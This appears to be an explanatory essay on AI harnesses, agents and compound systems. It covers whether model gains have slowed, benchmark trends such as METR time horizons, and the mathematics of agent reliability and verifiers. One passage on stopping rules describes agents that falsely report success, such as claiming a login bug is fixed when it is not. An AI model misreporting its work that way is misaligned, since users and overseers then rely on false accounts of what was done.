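# Progress in AI through tools, workflows and human oversight rather than better models

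## What a model is and what is built around it

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to produce more text. Products such as ChatGPT, or the programming assistants Codex and Claude Code, combine one or more of these models with a large amount of ordinary software, which gives the model documents, runs searches and programs in response to its output, and checks the results. Many people in industry and research believe that the gains from better models are slowing, and that progress in artificial intelligence (AI) will come mainly from this surrounding software and from the people who direct and review its work. Judging that claim requires distinguishing the model from what surrounds it, and engineers only recently began to settle on names for the two.

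A *model* is the trained network alone, which takes an input and returns an output. It keeps no memory between calls and stops after answering one prompt, according to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models. The *harness* (many engineers say *scaffold*) is the software around a model that builds its input, runs its tool calls, checks its output and decides when to stop. A *tool call* is a structured request from the model, for instance to search the web or run a program, which the harness carries out. An *agent* is a model in a harness that lets it repeatedly choose its next action until a task ends. If people or code fix the steps in advance, the arrangement is a *workflow*. *System* is the widest term and also includes people, such as a programmer who reads an agent's changes before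 accepting them.

People still use "harness" and "scaffold" loosely. Hugging Face wrote its glossary after a colleague heard many differing explanations of the two terms at a machine-learning conference. Researchers also use the term *evaluation harness* for software that gives an agent test tasks and scores it. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven agent products, most of them for programming, says that an evaluation harness wraps an agent, while an agent's own harness wraps a model.

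### One bug, step by step

Suppose that a website lets people log in with an empty password field, an example bug from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. A programmer asks Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes what happens next.

The harness first builds the *context*, which is all the text the model receives at one step. Codex puts the programmer's request last, after general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of which folders the agent may change and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the user, and the name of the folder it is working in. Each tool is defined in a fixed format. The definition of the tool for running commands, for example, has fields for the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit.

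The model then returns either a final message or a tool call. Here its first output will probably be a request to print the file that handles logins. The request is only text, so nothing happens on the programmer's computer until the harness runs the command. The harness then adds the request and the result to the context and sends all of it back to the model, because the model keeps nothing from the previous call. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, a newsletter article, gives a plausible sequence for such a repair: the agent reads several files, runs the existing tests to see which fail, edits the code, runs the tests again, corrects a formatting error and runs them once more. The context grows with every round. When it passes a threshold, Codex replaces the history with a shorter stand-in so the work can continue.

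In Codex, the loop ends when the model writes a message to the user without making another tool call. That stopping rule is weak on its own, because the model can write "I have fixed the login bug" when it hasn't. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) treats agents that meet an obstacle and report a success that never happened as the central reason for having a harness, and recommends using ordinary code to check the actual result. For the login bug, such a check could submit an empty password and pass only if the site refuses it. Barbaste and colleagues report that the harness of Hermes, an open-source agent, can block the model's attempt to finish. In Claude Code, a user can set a completion condition that a separate model evaluates after each turn, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Harnesses can also limit the number of turns. The agent in *From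 Translation to Superset* (2026) stops after 50 by default, whether or not it has finished.

An earlier form of this loop appears in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). *ReAct* starts from agents that choose at each step from a set A of actions, such as looking something up, and then receive an observation. It enlarges the set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of all language. An action from L is called a thought. A thought changes nothing in the world and returns no observation, but it stays in the context, so the model can write down a plan or note what is still missing before it acts again.

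The researchers tested ReAct, which mixes thoughts and actions, by giving PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, a simple interface to Wikipedia and a few worked examples. On Fever, a test of checking factual claims, ReAct scored 60.9%, against 56.3% for reasoning without any lookup. On HotpotQA, whose questions draw on two or more articles, it scored slightly lower, 27.4% against 29.4%. The researchers also read a sample of wrong HotpotQA answers and attributed 56% of the failures of pure reasoning to invented facts, but none of ReAct's. Of ReAct's failures, 47% were faults of reasoning, including getting stuck repeating the same step, and another 23% followed searches that returned nothing useful.

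Researchers disagree about why the method worked. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributed its performance on tasks such as ALFWorld, a text-based household game, to how closely the worked examples resembled the test problems, and found no benefit from interleaving thought and action in itself. The objection concerns a way of prompting the models of 2022 and 2023. The cycle of acting, observing and acting again has outlasted that prompting method, and all eleven products that Barbaste and colleagues examined use some variant of the cycle.

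### The parts of a harness

Researchers cut the harness up differently. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, count six components, Barbaste and colleagues seven, and Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, twelve modules. Most of the differences come from lumping and splitting, and six parts cover the common ground:

- Tools are the actions open to the model, and their design also settles how much of its surroundings the model can observe.
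- Context management selects what the model sees at each step and condenses or drops the rest.
- Control flow is the code that calls the model, passes results back, starts any helper agents and ends the run.
- Verification compares the outcome with what the task required, by running tests or by asking another model or a person.
- Permissions determine which actions run at once, which wait for someone's approval and which the harness refuses.
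- Logs keep a record of every call and result, from which a person can later reconstruct what went wrong.

The harness, the software built around a model, can be very small. Mini-SWE-agent, a research program, has a complete harness of about 100 lines of code, with one tool and a simple loop, while Codex has roughly 1.1 million lines. Yet Mini-SWE-agent's reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, are in the same range as those of far larger products, although Barbaste and colleagues warn that the figures are self-reported and come from different models and dates. Much of the code in commercial harnesses is for safety, convenience and extensions. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) cites another study's finding that only about 1.6% of Claude Code's code is AI decision logic and the rest is harness. That figure also calls for caution, because line counts show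 where programmers spent their effort but are weak evidence of what makes a task succeed.

### Compound AI systems

*The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) was the first influential account of how attention was moving from models to what is built around them, and it appeared before "harness" became the usual word for this. It defined a compound AI system as one that "tackles AI tasks using multiple interacting components", such as repeated calls to a model, a search component or outside tools. It described an AI model as "simply a statistical model".

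Their examples included AlphaCode 2, which generated up to a million candidate programs for a coding problem and filtered them by running and scoring them. AlphaGeometry paired a language model, which suggested constructions, with a symbolic engine that worked out what followed from each. For each medical question, Medprompt looked up similar solved cases, then had GPT-4 produce and judge up to 11 solutions. They also listed ChatGPT Plus, with its web browser, code interpreter and image generator, and the many products that retrieve documents before answering.

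A few lines of code outside a model can determine whether it outscores another. On MMLU, a broad academic test, Google's Gemini scored 83.7% and GPT-4 scored 86.4% when the prompt included five worked examples. Google then had Gemini reason through each question 32 times and used the most common answer if enough of the answers agreed. This raised Gemini's score to 90.04%.

Zaharia and colleagues gave four reasons to expect more of this. First, engineering a system can improve results more cheaply than training a bigger model. In their hypothetical example, loosely based on AlphaCode, a model solves 30% of contest problems. Tripling the training budget might raise that to 35%, while sampling many answers and testing each might raise it to 80%. Second, a system can use fresh or access-restricted data missing from the model's training data. Third, developers can filter the system's output, and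 fourth, they can adjust how much they spend per answer to suit the application. These reasons apply even if models keep improving, and the same article describes models as continually getting better, with "no clear end in sight" to their scaling. The later, stronger claim that systems matter because model gains are running out needs separate evidence.

"Compound AI system" is a broader term than "agent". De Macedo's definition of an agent harness sets four conditions: a loop in which each step depends on the last observation, tools that can change something outside the model, context selected according to the task, and at least one control that works regardless of what the model outputs. Gemini's 32-way vote does not meet these conditions, and neither does an autocomplete feature that suggests the next line of code. *Harnessing LLMs for Reliable Academic Supervision* (2026) defines a harness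 more broadly, as all the deterministic code around a model, so even a bare chat window has a trivial one. The broad definition is more useful for studying where progress comes from, because a document search attached to a chatbot is outside the model whether or not the combination counts as an agent.

### Three hard cases

A model can be trained to search while it reasons. Yao and colleagues showed this on a small scale in 2022 with ReAct, a method that combines reasoning and searching. When they only prompted models of 8 and 62 billion parameters to use ReAct, it performed worst of the four methods tested. After they trained the models on 3,000 successful runs, it performed best, and the 8-billion-parameter model beat the larger one prompted with any of the four methods. Training had moved the searching behavior from the prompt, which is part of the harness, into the network. Guo and colleagues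 describe the same change for planning, checking and error recovery in more recent models. The search engine itself remains outside the model, but the developer does not always run it. Codex gives the model a command tool that runs on the programmer's machine and a web search that OpenAI's own service provides. To a developer who uses that service, searching can look like something the model does by itself.

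If developers keep moving functions from the harness into the model, harnesses offer a preview of later models. *AI System to Model Innovation*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, advises governments to watch harnesses for that reason. However, there are limits to what can be moved. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) trained a student model on records of a harness at work. The harness still did significantly better than a student of the same class as the model inside it. They closed the gap only by enlarging the student, lengthening its written reasoning or making the task easier.

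A vendor may also train a model for the harness it sells. Codex and Claude Code both summarise a long session when the context is nearly full. *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark for extended programming work, describes versions that do so at about 90% and 80% of capacity respectively. The OpenAI models in that comparison were trained for this operation. Bolin adds that the shortened history in Codex includes an encrypted item that outside developers cannot read, which preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. The harness triggers the summary and the model's training makes it work, so the result cannot sensibly be credited to either alone. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) concludes that a benchmark score does not belong to a model's weights alone, and this applies especially here.

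Routing also blurs the line between a model and what is built around it. Latent Space, an engineering newsletter, recounted that when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, early testers could not tell whether the name referred to one model or several. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described it as a "unified system" with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them for each request. Smaller versions took over once a user had reached a usage limit. OpenAI planned to merge these abilities into a single model. If the merger had changed none of the answers, users would have noticed no difference, even though the choice between quick and slow thinking would have moved from the harness into the model.

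The Decoder reports that OpenAI later withdrew the router for free and $5 subscribers, but other companies also route requests, sometimes between different vendors' models. GitHub's Copilot, in its automatic mode, picks among Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and shows which one it chose when the user hovers over the reply, according to GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed requests that tripped a filter for sensitive content to the weaker Opus 4.8 and notified the user, according to *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞. It is therefore too strong to call the routing in these products "silent", although the name a product is sold under does not tell a user which model answered.

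Published definitions do not settle whether a router belongs to the model or the harness. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) counts routing as part of the harness. Guo and colleagues do too, but they group all the models the router chooses among into one "model layer", so GPT-5's several networks would be a single term in their formula. OpenAI kept training its router on users' behaviour, so the router does not fit well with any definition of the harness as deterministic code.

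The line between model and harness is a convention, but it is useful because it separates parts that a developer can change independently. According to Hugging Face's glossary, fixing a badly designed context takes an edit and a new release when the model is in use, but another training run if the model has learned from it. A developer can also put a new model into an old harness, or an old model into a new harness, and measure the difference, provided the vendor discloses which model produced the output.

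## The claim that progress moves to systems, and whether model gains have slowed

People who expect AI to advance through harnesses, workflows and human review, and not through better models, seldom write out their reasoning in full. As an argument, it has four premises:

1. Gains from better models are slowing.
2. Changes to the harness around a fixed model bring large gains.
3. The next model does not erase those gains.
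4. Integration limits the use of AI more than intelligence does. The hard part is connecting a model to an organisation's data, rules and routines.

The conclusion is that future progress will come mainly from systems.

A case for investing in systems can be made without assuming that model gains are slowing. Gains are slowing if, with the harness held fixed, each new model adds less than the last to the share of tasks completed. Harnesses matter if a better one greatly raises the share that the same model completes, and their benefit lasts if the better harness also greatly raises the next model's share. These gains can vary independently. Suppose the old model completes 50% of the tasks in the old harness and 65% in the new one, while the new model completes 70% and 80%. The harness is well worth improving, since it adds 15 points to the old model and 10 to the new one, even though changing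 the model alone adds 20.

Whether model gains have slowed affects how strong a conclusion one can draw. The strong version of the claim, that progress will come from systems instead of models, is false if models keep improving quickly. The weak version, that progress will come from systems as well as models, requires only that harness gains be large and lasting. A third, conditional version is that systems could keep AI improving for some time if models stalled. One can accept this version without a view on whether a stall is near.

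A slowdown in model gains does not prove the strong version of the claim either. If larger training runs stop producing gains, researchers may find better training methods that improve the models again. Gains from harnesses might also run out at about the same time.

### Who holds which version

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, came close to the conditional version in November 2024. At the company's Ignite conference, he described scaling laws, the patterns that link a model's size and training data to its performance, as empirical observations rather than physical laws. He welcomed doubt about them because it encourages new model designs, data and system architectures. In a post at the end of 2025 about the year ahead, he wrote that the industry would move from models to systems in putting AI to practical use. That post makes the weak version of the claim, since Nadella also wrote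 there of exponential growth in model capabilities, though people often cite it as if it announced the end of model progress. Zaharia and colleagues also made the weak version, as they expected scaling to continue in their account of compound AI systems.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the economy slowly, because organisations take a long time to turn new methods into products and to reorganise work around them. This argument about integration would still hold after a year of very rapid model progress, so it is not evidence that models have stalled.

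A more direct claim of a slowdown came in November 2026 from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), for which Stanford University convenes a panel of experts every five years. According to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), the panel concluded that scaling, or using ever more computing power and data, had driven the main advances of the past five years. But new high-quality data was running short, and computing for the largest models had become too expensive. The panel looks to better algorithms, more compact models and longer reasoning for further progress. The first two are changes to the model itself. Longer reasoning depends partly on how much computing a system uses for each answer, but models also have to learn to use the extra time. The panel thus mostly expects better models to come less from scaling and more from other methods, which gives little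 support to the view that systems will take over from models.

### Why models seemed to have hit a wall

The idea of a "scaling wall" spread in November 2024. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Pretraining is the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents.

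Data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, support these reports. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale, because individual benchmarks tend to reach their ceiling within one to three years. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores about 126 and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o about 130, a gain of four points in 20 months. Orion, which OpenAI released as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and described as its largest model so far, scored 137. But o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model released four weeks earlier, scored 141.

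GPT-5's release in August 2025 revived talk that model progress had stalled. Many users found it a modest improvement, and some asked for GPT-4o back. On Epoch's index, it scored barely a point more than o3-pro, which had come out two months before. But it scored about 24 points more than GPT-4, while GPT-4 had scored only about seven more than GPT-3.5. The estimates for the older models are imprecise, but the contrast is large. OpenAI had released so many models between GPT-4 and GPT-5 that no single step looked dramatic. People who judge the pace of progress by how surprising each launch feels will underestimate it when launches become more frequent.

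### Slower pretraining need not mean slower models

Much of the disagreement arises because the phrase "better models" is ambiguous. Researchers track pretraining by its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Loss can level off while the finished model continues to improve, because developers train it further after pretraining. One such method is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Developers used this method to produce *reasoning models*, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

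OpenAI has not published the pretraining loss of GPT-4o or o3, but outside analysts generally think o3 was built on a base model much like GPT-4o's. If they are right, pretraining loss would show hardly any progress between the two models, even though Epoch AI gives the versions of GPT-4o scores of 128 to 130 and o3 a score of 147.

The Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed enough for a cleaner comparison. It trained its reasoning model R1 from the same pretrained base as its ordinary model V3. Epoch estimates that pretraining the base took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and that the further training that produced R1 took about 6 × 10²³, less than a fifth as much. In software tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, V3 managed tasks that take a person about 18 minutes, and R1 managed tasks that take about 27 minutes. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and the gain is much smaller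 than the gain from GPT-4o to o3, but it required no new pretraining.

Total training compute doesn't show whether model gains have slowed either. Epoch estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4 and OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-5, roughly an eighth as many. Both estimates are rough, but even the upper end of Epoch's range for GPT-5 is less than half its central estimate for Grok 4. GPT-5 still scored higher on both Epoch's index and METR's tasks.

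Returns from pretraining alone had become disappointing by late 2024, but it was wrong to infer that models would improve more slowly. Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights just as pretraining does, and its gains remain when a developer moves the model to a different harness. People overlook this source of better models if they equate a model with its pretraining.

### The pace of improvement since 2024

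To test whether progress had changed speed, Epoch AI selected the 17 models that had set a new record on its index from 149 released between December 2021 and December 2025. It then compared how well one straight line and two joined lines fit these records, with the meeting point of the two lines estimated from the data. The best fit had a bend on 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date (90% interval 6 to 11) and by 15.5 points a year afterwards (13 to 18). The date of the bend is much less certain and could lie anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024.

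Seventeen data points are few, and Epoch AI did not compare the bent line with a smooth exponential curve, which might have fitted as well. This leaves uncertainty about how progress sped up, but none of these curves shows a slowdown. In a separate calculation, Epoch found that the record had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A developer who had stayed with the older kind of model would have seen slow progress.

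Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight possible curves to early data on four measures and checked how well each curve predicted later models. Progress had accelerated on the general index, on METR's software tasks and on a combined mathematics index, and reasoning models were improving two to three times as fast as others. Progress on the fourth measure was steady. Epoch cautions that the first three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply.

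METR's measure, the *time horizon*, has a more intuitive unit. METR records how long skilled people need for each task, then estimates the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026 and revised the horizon's doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. At that rate, the horizon grows about seventeenfold in a year.

A tenfold increase in time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

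This bears on the acceleration because models crossed the easy stretch just when progress seemed to speed up. In METR's earlier data, Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of about 6 minutes in February 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 56 minutes a year later. Part of that increase fell within the easy stretch. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes in November 2025, with a very wide interval of 109 to 1,225, and nearly all of that further growth came in the range where longer tasks are harder again.

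Errors in the human times threaten the trend less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts, small numbers of attempts and guessed durations. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate of growth is therefore more reliable than a claim that a model can do five hours of work.

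The latest measurements are from 20 November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that called for judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor was not surprised by the weakness on open-ended tasks. METR still rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

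Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, also recorded steep increases. Lynch (2026) reported in a summary, *Inside the AI Index*, that agents' success rate on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks done through a computer's command line, rose from 20% in 2025 to 77.3%. Their success rate on cybersecurity problems rose from 15% in 2024 to 93%. Models still did badly at telling the time, multi-step planning and financial analysis. Gains this large are hard to reconcile with a slowdown, but they were measured on agents, so better harnesses may account for some of the improvement.

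The mathematical results of autumn 2026 raise the same difficulty more strikingly. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found a completely new construction in the proof. OpenAI supplied a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Lean is part of the system, and a harness can also help by running many attempts. But Lean can only reject a faulty proof, and a person or a model still has to produce a correct one. The models of 2024 could not have produced this result in any harness then available.

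### Tests that hold the harness fixed

Isolating the model's effect requires keeping the harness the same and changing only the network. The effect is then P(M′, H) − P(M, H). Few long-running measurements do this, but those that come close deserve more weight than a comparison of the best agents from two different years.

WeirdML, the measure on which Epoch found no acceleration, is one of them. A model writes code for unusual machine-learning problems without outside tools and gets five attempts to submit something that works, which leaves little room for a better harness to help. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts the scores into equivalent human working time and finds that this time doubled about every five months, from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

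A single steady rate of doubling describes these figures well enough, which fits Epoch's finding. The horizon doubled roughly every four months from GPT-4 to o1-preview in September 2024, and roughly every six and a half months from o1-preview to Opus 4.6, which could suggest a slowdown. But the interval for GPT-4 runs from 4 to 51 minutes, and if the true value was near the top of that range, most of the difference disappears. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Opus 4.6, the doubling time was a little over four months.

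*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) went further and separated a model's judgment from its ability to write code. It contains eight open-ended problems of the kind AI researchers work on. The model under test designs an experiment, reads the result and decides what to try next. A coding agent, the same one for every model, carries out the experiments and reports back. The run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time.

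Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best attempt on each as the standard. A model that reaches the expert's score with half the experimental compute has a multiplier of 2. Of the 20 models tested, released between 2023 and 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, the multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since.

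The same models show no change of pace when measured by final score instead, with a doubling every 14.6 months throughout. The two results are compatible. If an expert's score rises quickly at first and then flattens, each further point takes more and more computing, so a model that ends slightly higher on the flat part of the curve saves a great deal of computing relative to the expert. TasteVal is therefore weak evidence that models began improving four or five times faster in 2026, particularly since it has only eight tasks and less than a year of data.

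Holding the harness fixed can also be unfair to new models. A model trained for its vendor's own harness, as OpenAI's were for Codex, loses the benefit of that training in a neutral test. Fixed-harness tests are therefore more likely to understate recent progress than to exaggerate it.

Gains from better models had not slowed by December 2026. Measurements differ on whether progress accelerated, and by how much, but those that best isolate the model's contribution show at least a steady rate. The strong version of the claim is that progress will come from systems because models are running out of improvements, and these results contradict its premise about models.

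### How agents speed up the making of models

Companies that build models now use agents for much of the work, which is one reason the pace of progress has continued and which complicates any contrast between models and systems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the effect with unusual access to the company's internal information. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports the headline figure of 1.9, which is based on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's broader estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably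 explained most of the increase.

Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The lower end of the interval would be only a mild acceleration, but it would follow a period that was already faster than the years before.

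Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubling in the growth rate of AI capability would imply. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and improvements in algorithms. Suppose each had contributed one unit of growth a year. If total growth rises from two units to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, triple their earlier rate. Cotra gets 2.5 to 3 times with other plausible splits. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, the labour input must rise by the square of the speed-up, or about four- to ninefold for a speed-up of two to three. Because discoveries also get harder once the easy ones have been made, Cotra estimates a tenfold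 rise in labour input, but considers this figure very uncertain. Staff at Anthropic had informally estimated twelvefold.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes some of the faster progress instead to reinforcement learning having made improvements easier to find. Davidson also thinks a shortage of computing power could still hold research back later. Progress could also slow because a company cannot keep raising the share of its computing power that goes to reinforcement learning forever. Once that share is large, further growth has to come from more computing power or better methods.

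OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company reported that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but it expected overall progress to speed up by less because research has many other bottlenecks. People still chose the research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

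If these accounts are even roughly right, Anthropic and OpenAI put a model into a harness, have people direct it, and use the resulting system to produce the next model. Improvements to the system then appear as model progress, so it is misleading to contrast better models with better systems at these companies.

### Work that gains little from a stronger model

Capability can rise rapidly without every user noticing. In November, OpenAI followed its September account with another, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, on its agents' uneven performance. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

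Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws a much more sceptical conclusion from data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. Naam uses an 80% success rate, which is stricter than METR's usual 50%. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of 1 September 2026. According to Naam, this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its employees' real tasks (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict.

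The gap in level is believable. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that its tasks are much cleaner than ordinary work, and that scores fall when people judge the whole result rather than just whether it passes automatic tests. The slow growth is harder to interpret, because employees give an agent more difficult jobs once it has proved itself on easier ones. OpenAI reported in September that its agents were doing increasingly complex work. The success rate on assigned work can therefore stay flat while the model improves. Naam's figures are good evidence that a benchmark horizon should not be read as a forecast of unsupervised office work, but weaker evidence that models have stopped getting better at that work.

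Cheaper models are a product of model progress, although developers' choice of them over the strongest model is sometimes taken as proof that extra capability no longer matters. GPT-5's router, which sent simple requests to a faster model, rested on a similar judgment about cost. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 nano, the smallest of the GPT-5 models of August 2025, scored about 140, slightly above the 137 of GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model six months before. A company could therefore have replaced GPT-4.5 with a much smaller model without any clear loss of general ability.

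Such choices do show that many tasks leave little room for a better model to improve results. If a model already turns 99 out of 100 meeting transcripts into an accurate list of decisions, a stronger one can get at most one more right. In other work, the obstacle is outside the model. An assistant that cannot open the purchasing records cannot match an invoice to its order, however intelligent it is, until somebody grants it access and connects the database.

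## How reliability is defined and calculated

*Reliability* is how consistently a system succeeds when it repeats the same kind of task, and how it fails when it does. *Capability* is what the system can do at all, even if only occasionally. Two assistants that each handle 99 of 100 meeting transcripts correctly have the same average accuracy, but they can differ in reliability. If one fails only on transcripts where two people talk at once, its owner can send those to a person. If the other fails on a different transcript each week for no visible reason, somebody has to check all of them.

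### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers express the difference with two measures. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds on 80% of its tries has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in four tries (pass@4) and a 41% chance of succeeding all four times (pass^4). Pass@4 is the right measure for a programmer who can test four attempted repairs and keep one that works, but an airline whose agent answers the same refund request from four customers needs a high pass^4. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) credits pass^k to τ-bench, a 2024 customer service test for agents. The paper describes an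 agent that approves a refund in three of five identical cases and denies it in the other two, which could expose the airline to legal claims.

Both formulas apply to one task at a time, and the evaluator then averages the results across tasks. Suppose an agent always solves the same eight tasks out of ten and never solves the other two. Its average accuracy, pass@4 and pass^4 are all 80%. Putting the average accuracy into the formulas would incorrectly give 99.8% for pass@4 and 41% for pass^4. To estimate the measures, an evaluator runs each task n times and counts the number of successes, c. The estimate of pass^k is C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. The estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k).

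### How errors compound

Success on a long task resembles pass^k within a single run, because many steps have to go right one after another. If a task has 20 steps and each succeeds independently 95% of the time, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To complete the task 90% of the time, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

By the same reasoning, METR's time horizons, which use a 50% success rate, would be much shorter under a stricter standard. If an agent had a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, a five-hour horizon at 50% would shrink to 97 minutes at 80% and about 4 minutes at 99%. Real agents don't fail at a constant rate, so these figures are only illustrations.

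A verifier can recover much of the loss. Suppose it catches 90% of errors, never rejects correct work and allows one retry. The agent completes a step correctly on the first attempt 95% of the time. In another 4.5% of cases (0.05 × 0.9), it makes an error that the verifier catches. The retry succeeds in 95% of those cases, which adds 4.3 percentage points. Each step now succeeds 99.3% of the time, and the whole task succeeds 86% of the time.

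More generally, let c be the share of errors the verifier catches and f the share of correct work it wrongly rejects. If the harness accepts the second attempt without another check, a step succeeds with probability

p + p(1 − p)(c − f)

The verifier therefore helps only if it rejects wrong work more often than right work. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions | One step | 20 steps |
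|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 95.0% | 36% |
| Verifier catches 90% of errors, one retry | 99.3% | 86% |
| Same verifier, retries until it accepts | 99.5% | 90% |
| Verifier catches 99% of errors, one retry | 99.7% | 94% |
| Verifier catches 90% but also rejects 10% of correct work, one retry | 98.8% | 79% |
| Verifier catches 90%, but only half of the retries succeed | 97.3% | 57% |
| No verifier, but the agent repairs half of its own mistakes | 97.5% | 60% |

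A better verifier helps more here than unlimited retries, because retries can't correct an error that goes undetected. False alarms reduce accuracy and also cost money, since they make the agent repeat more steps. It repeats about one step per task with no false alarms and nearly three with a false-alarm rate of 10%.

Errors are seldom independent. Suppose that an agent fails every step in 5% of tasks, perhaps because it has misread the instructions, and completes every step in the rest. Each step still succeeds 95% of the time on average, but so does the whole task, compared with 36% for a task of 20 independent steps. For a given average success rate per step, clustered errors therefore make long tasks more likely to succeed. But retries are useless in this example, because an agent that has misread the instructions will misread them again. A verifier that is itself a model may misread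 them the same way and approve the result.

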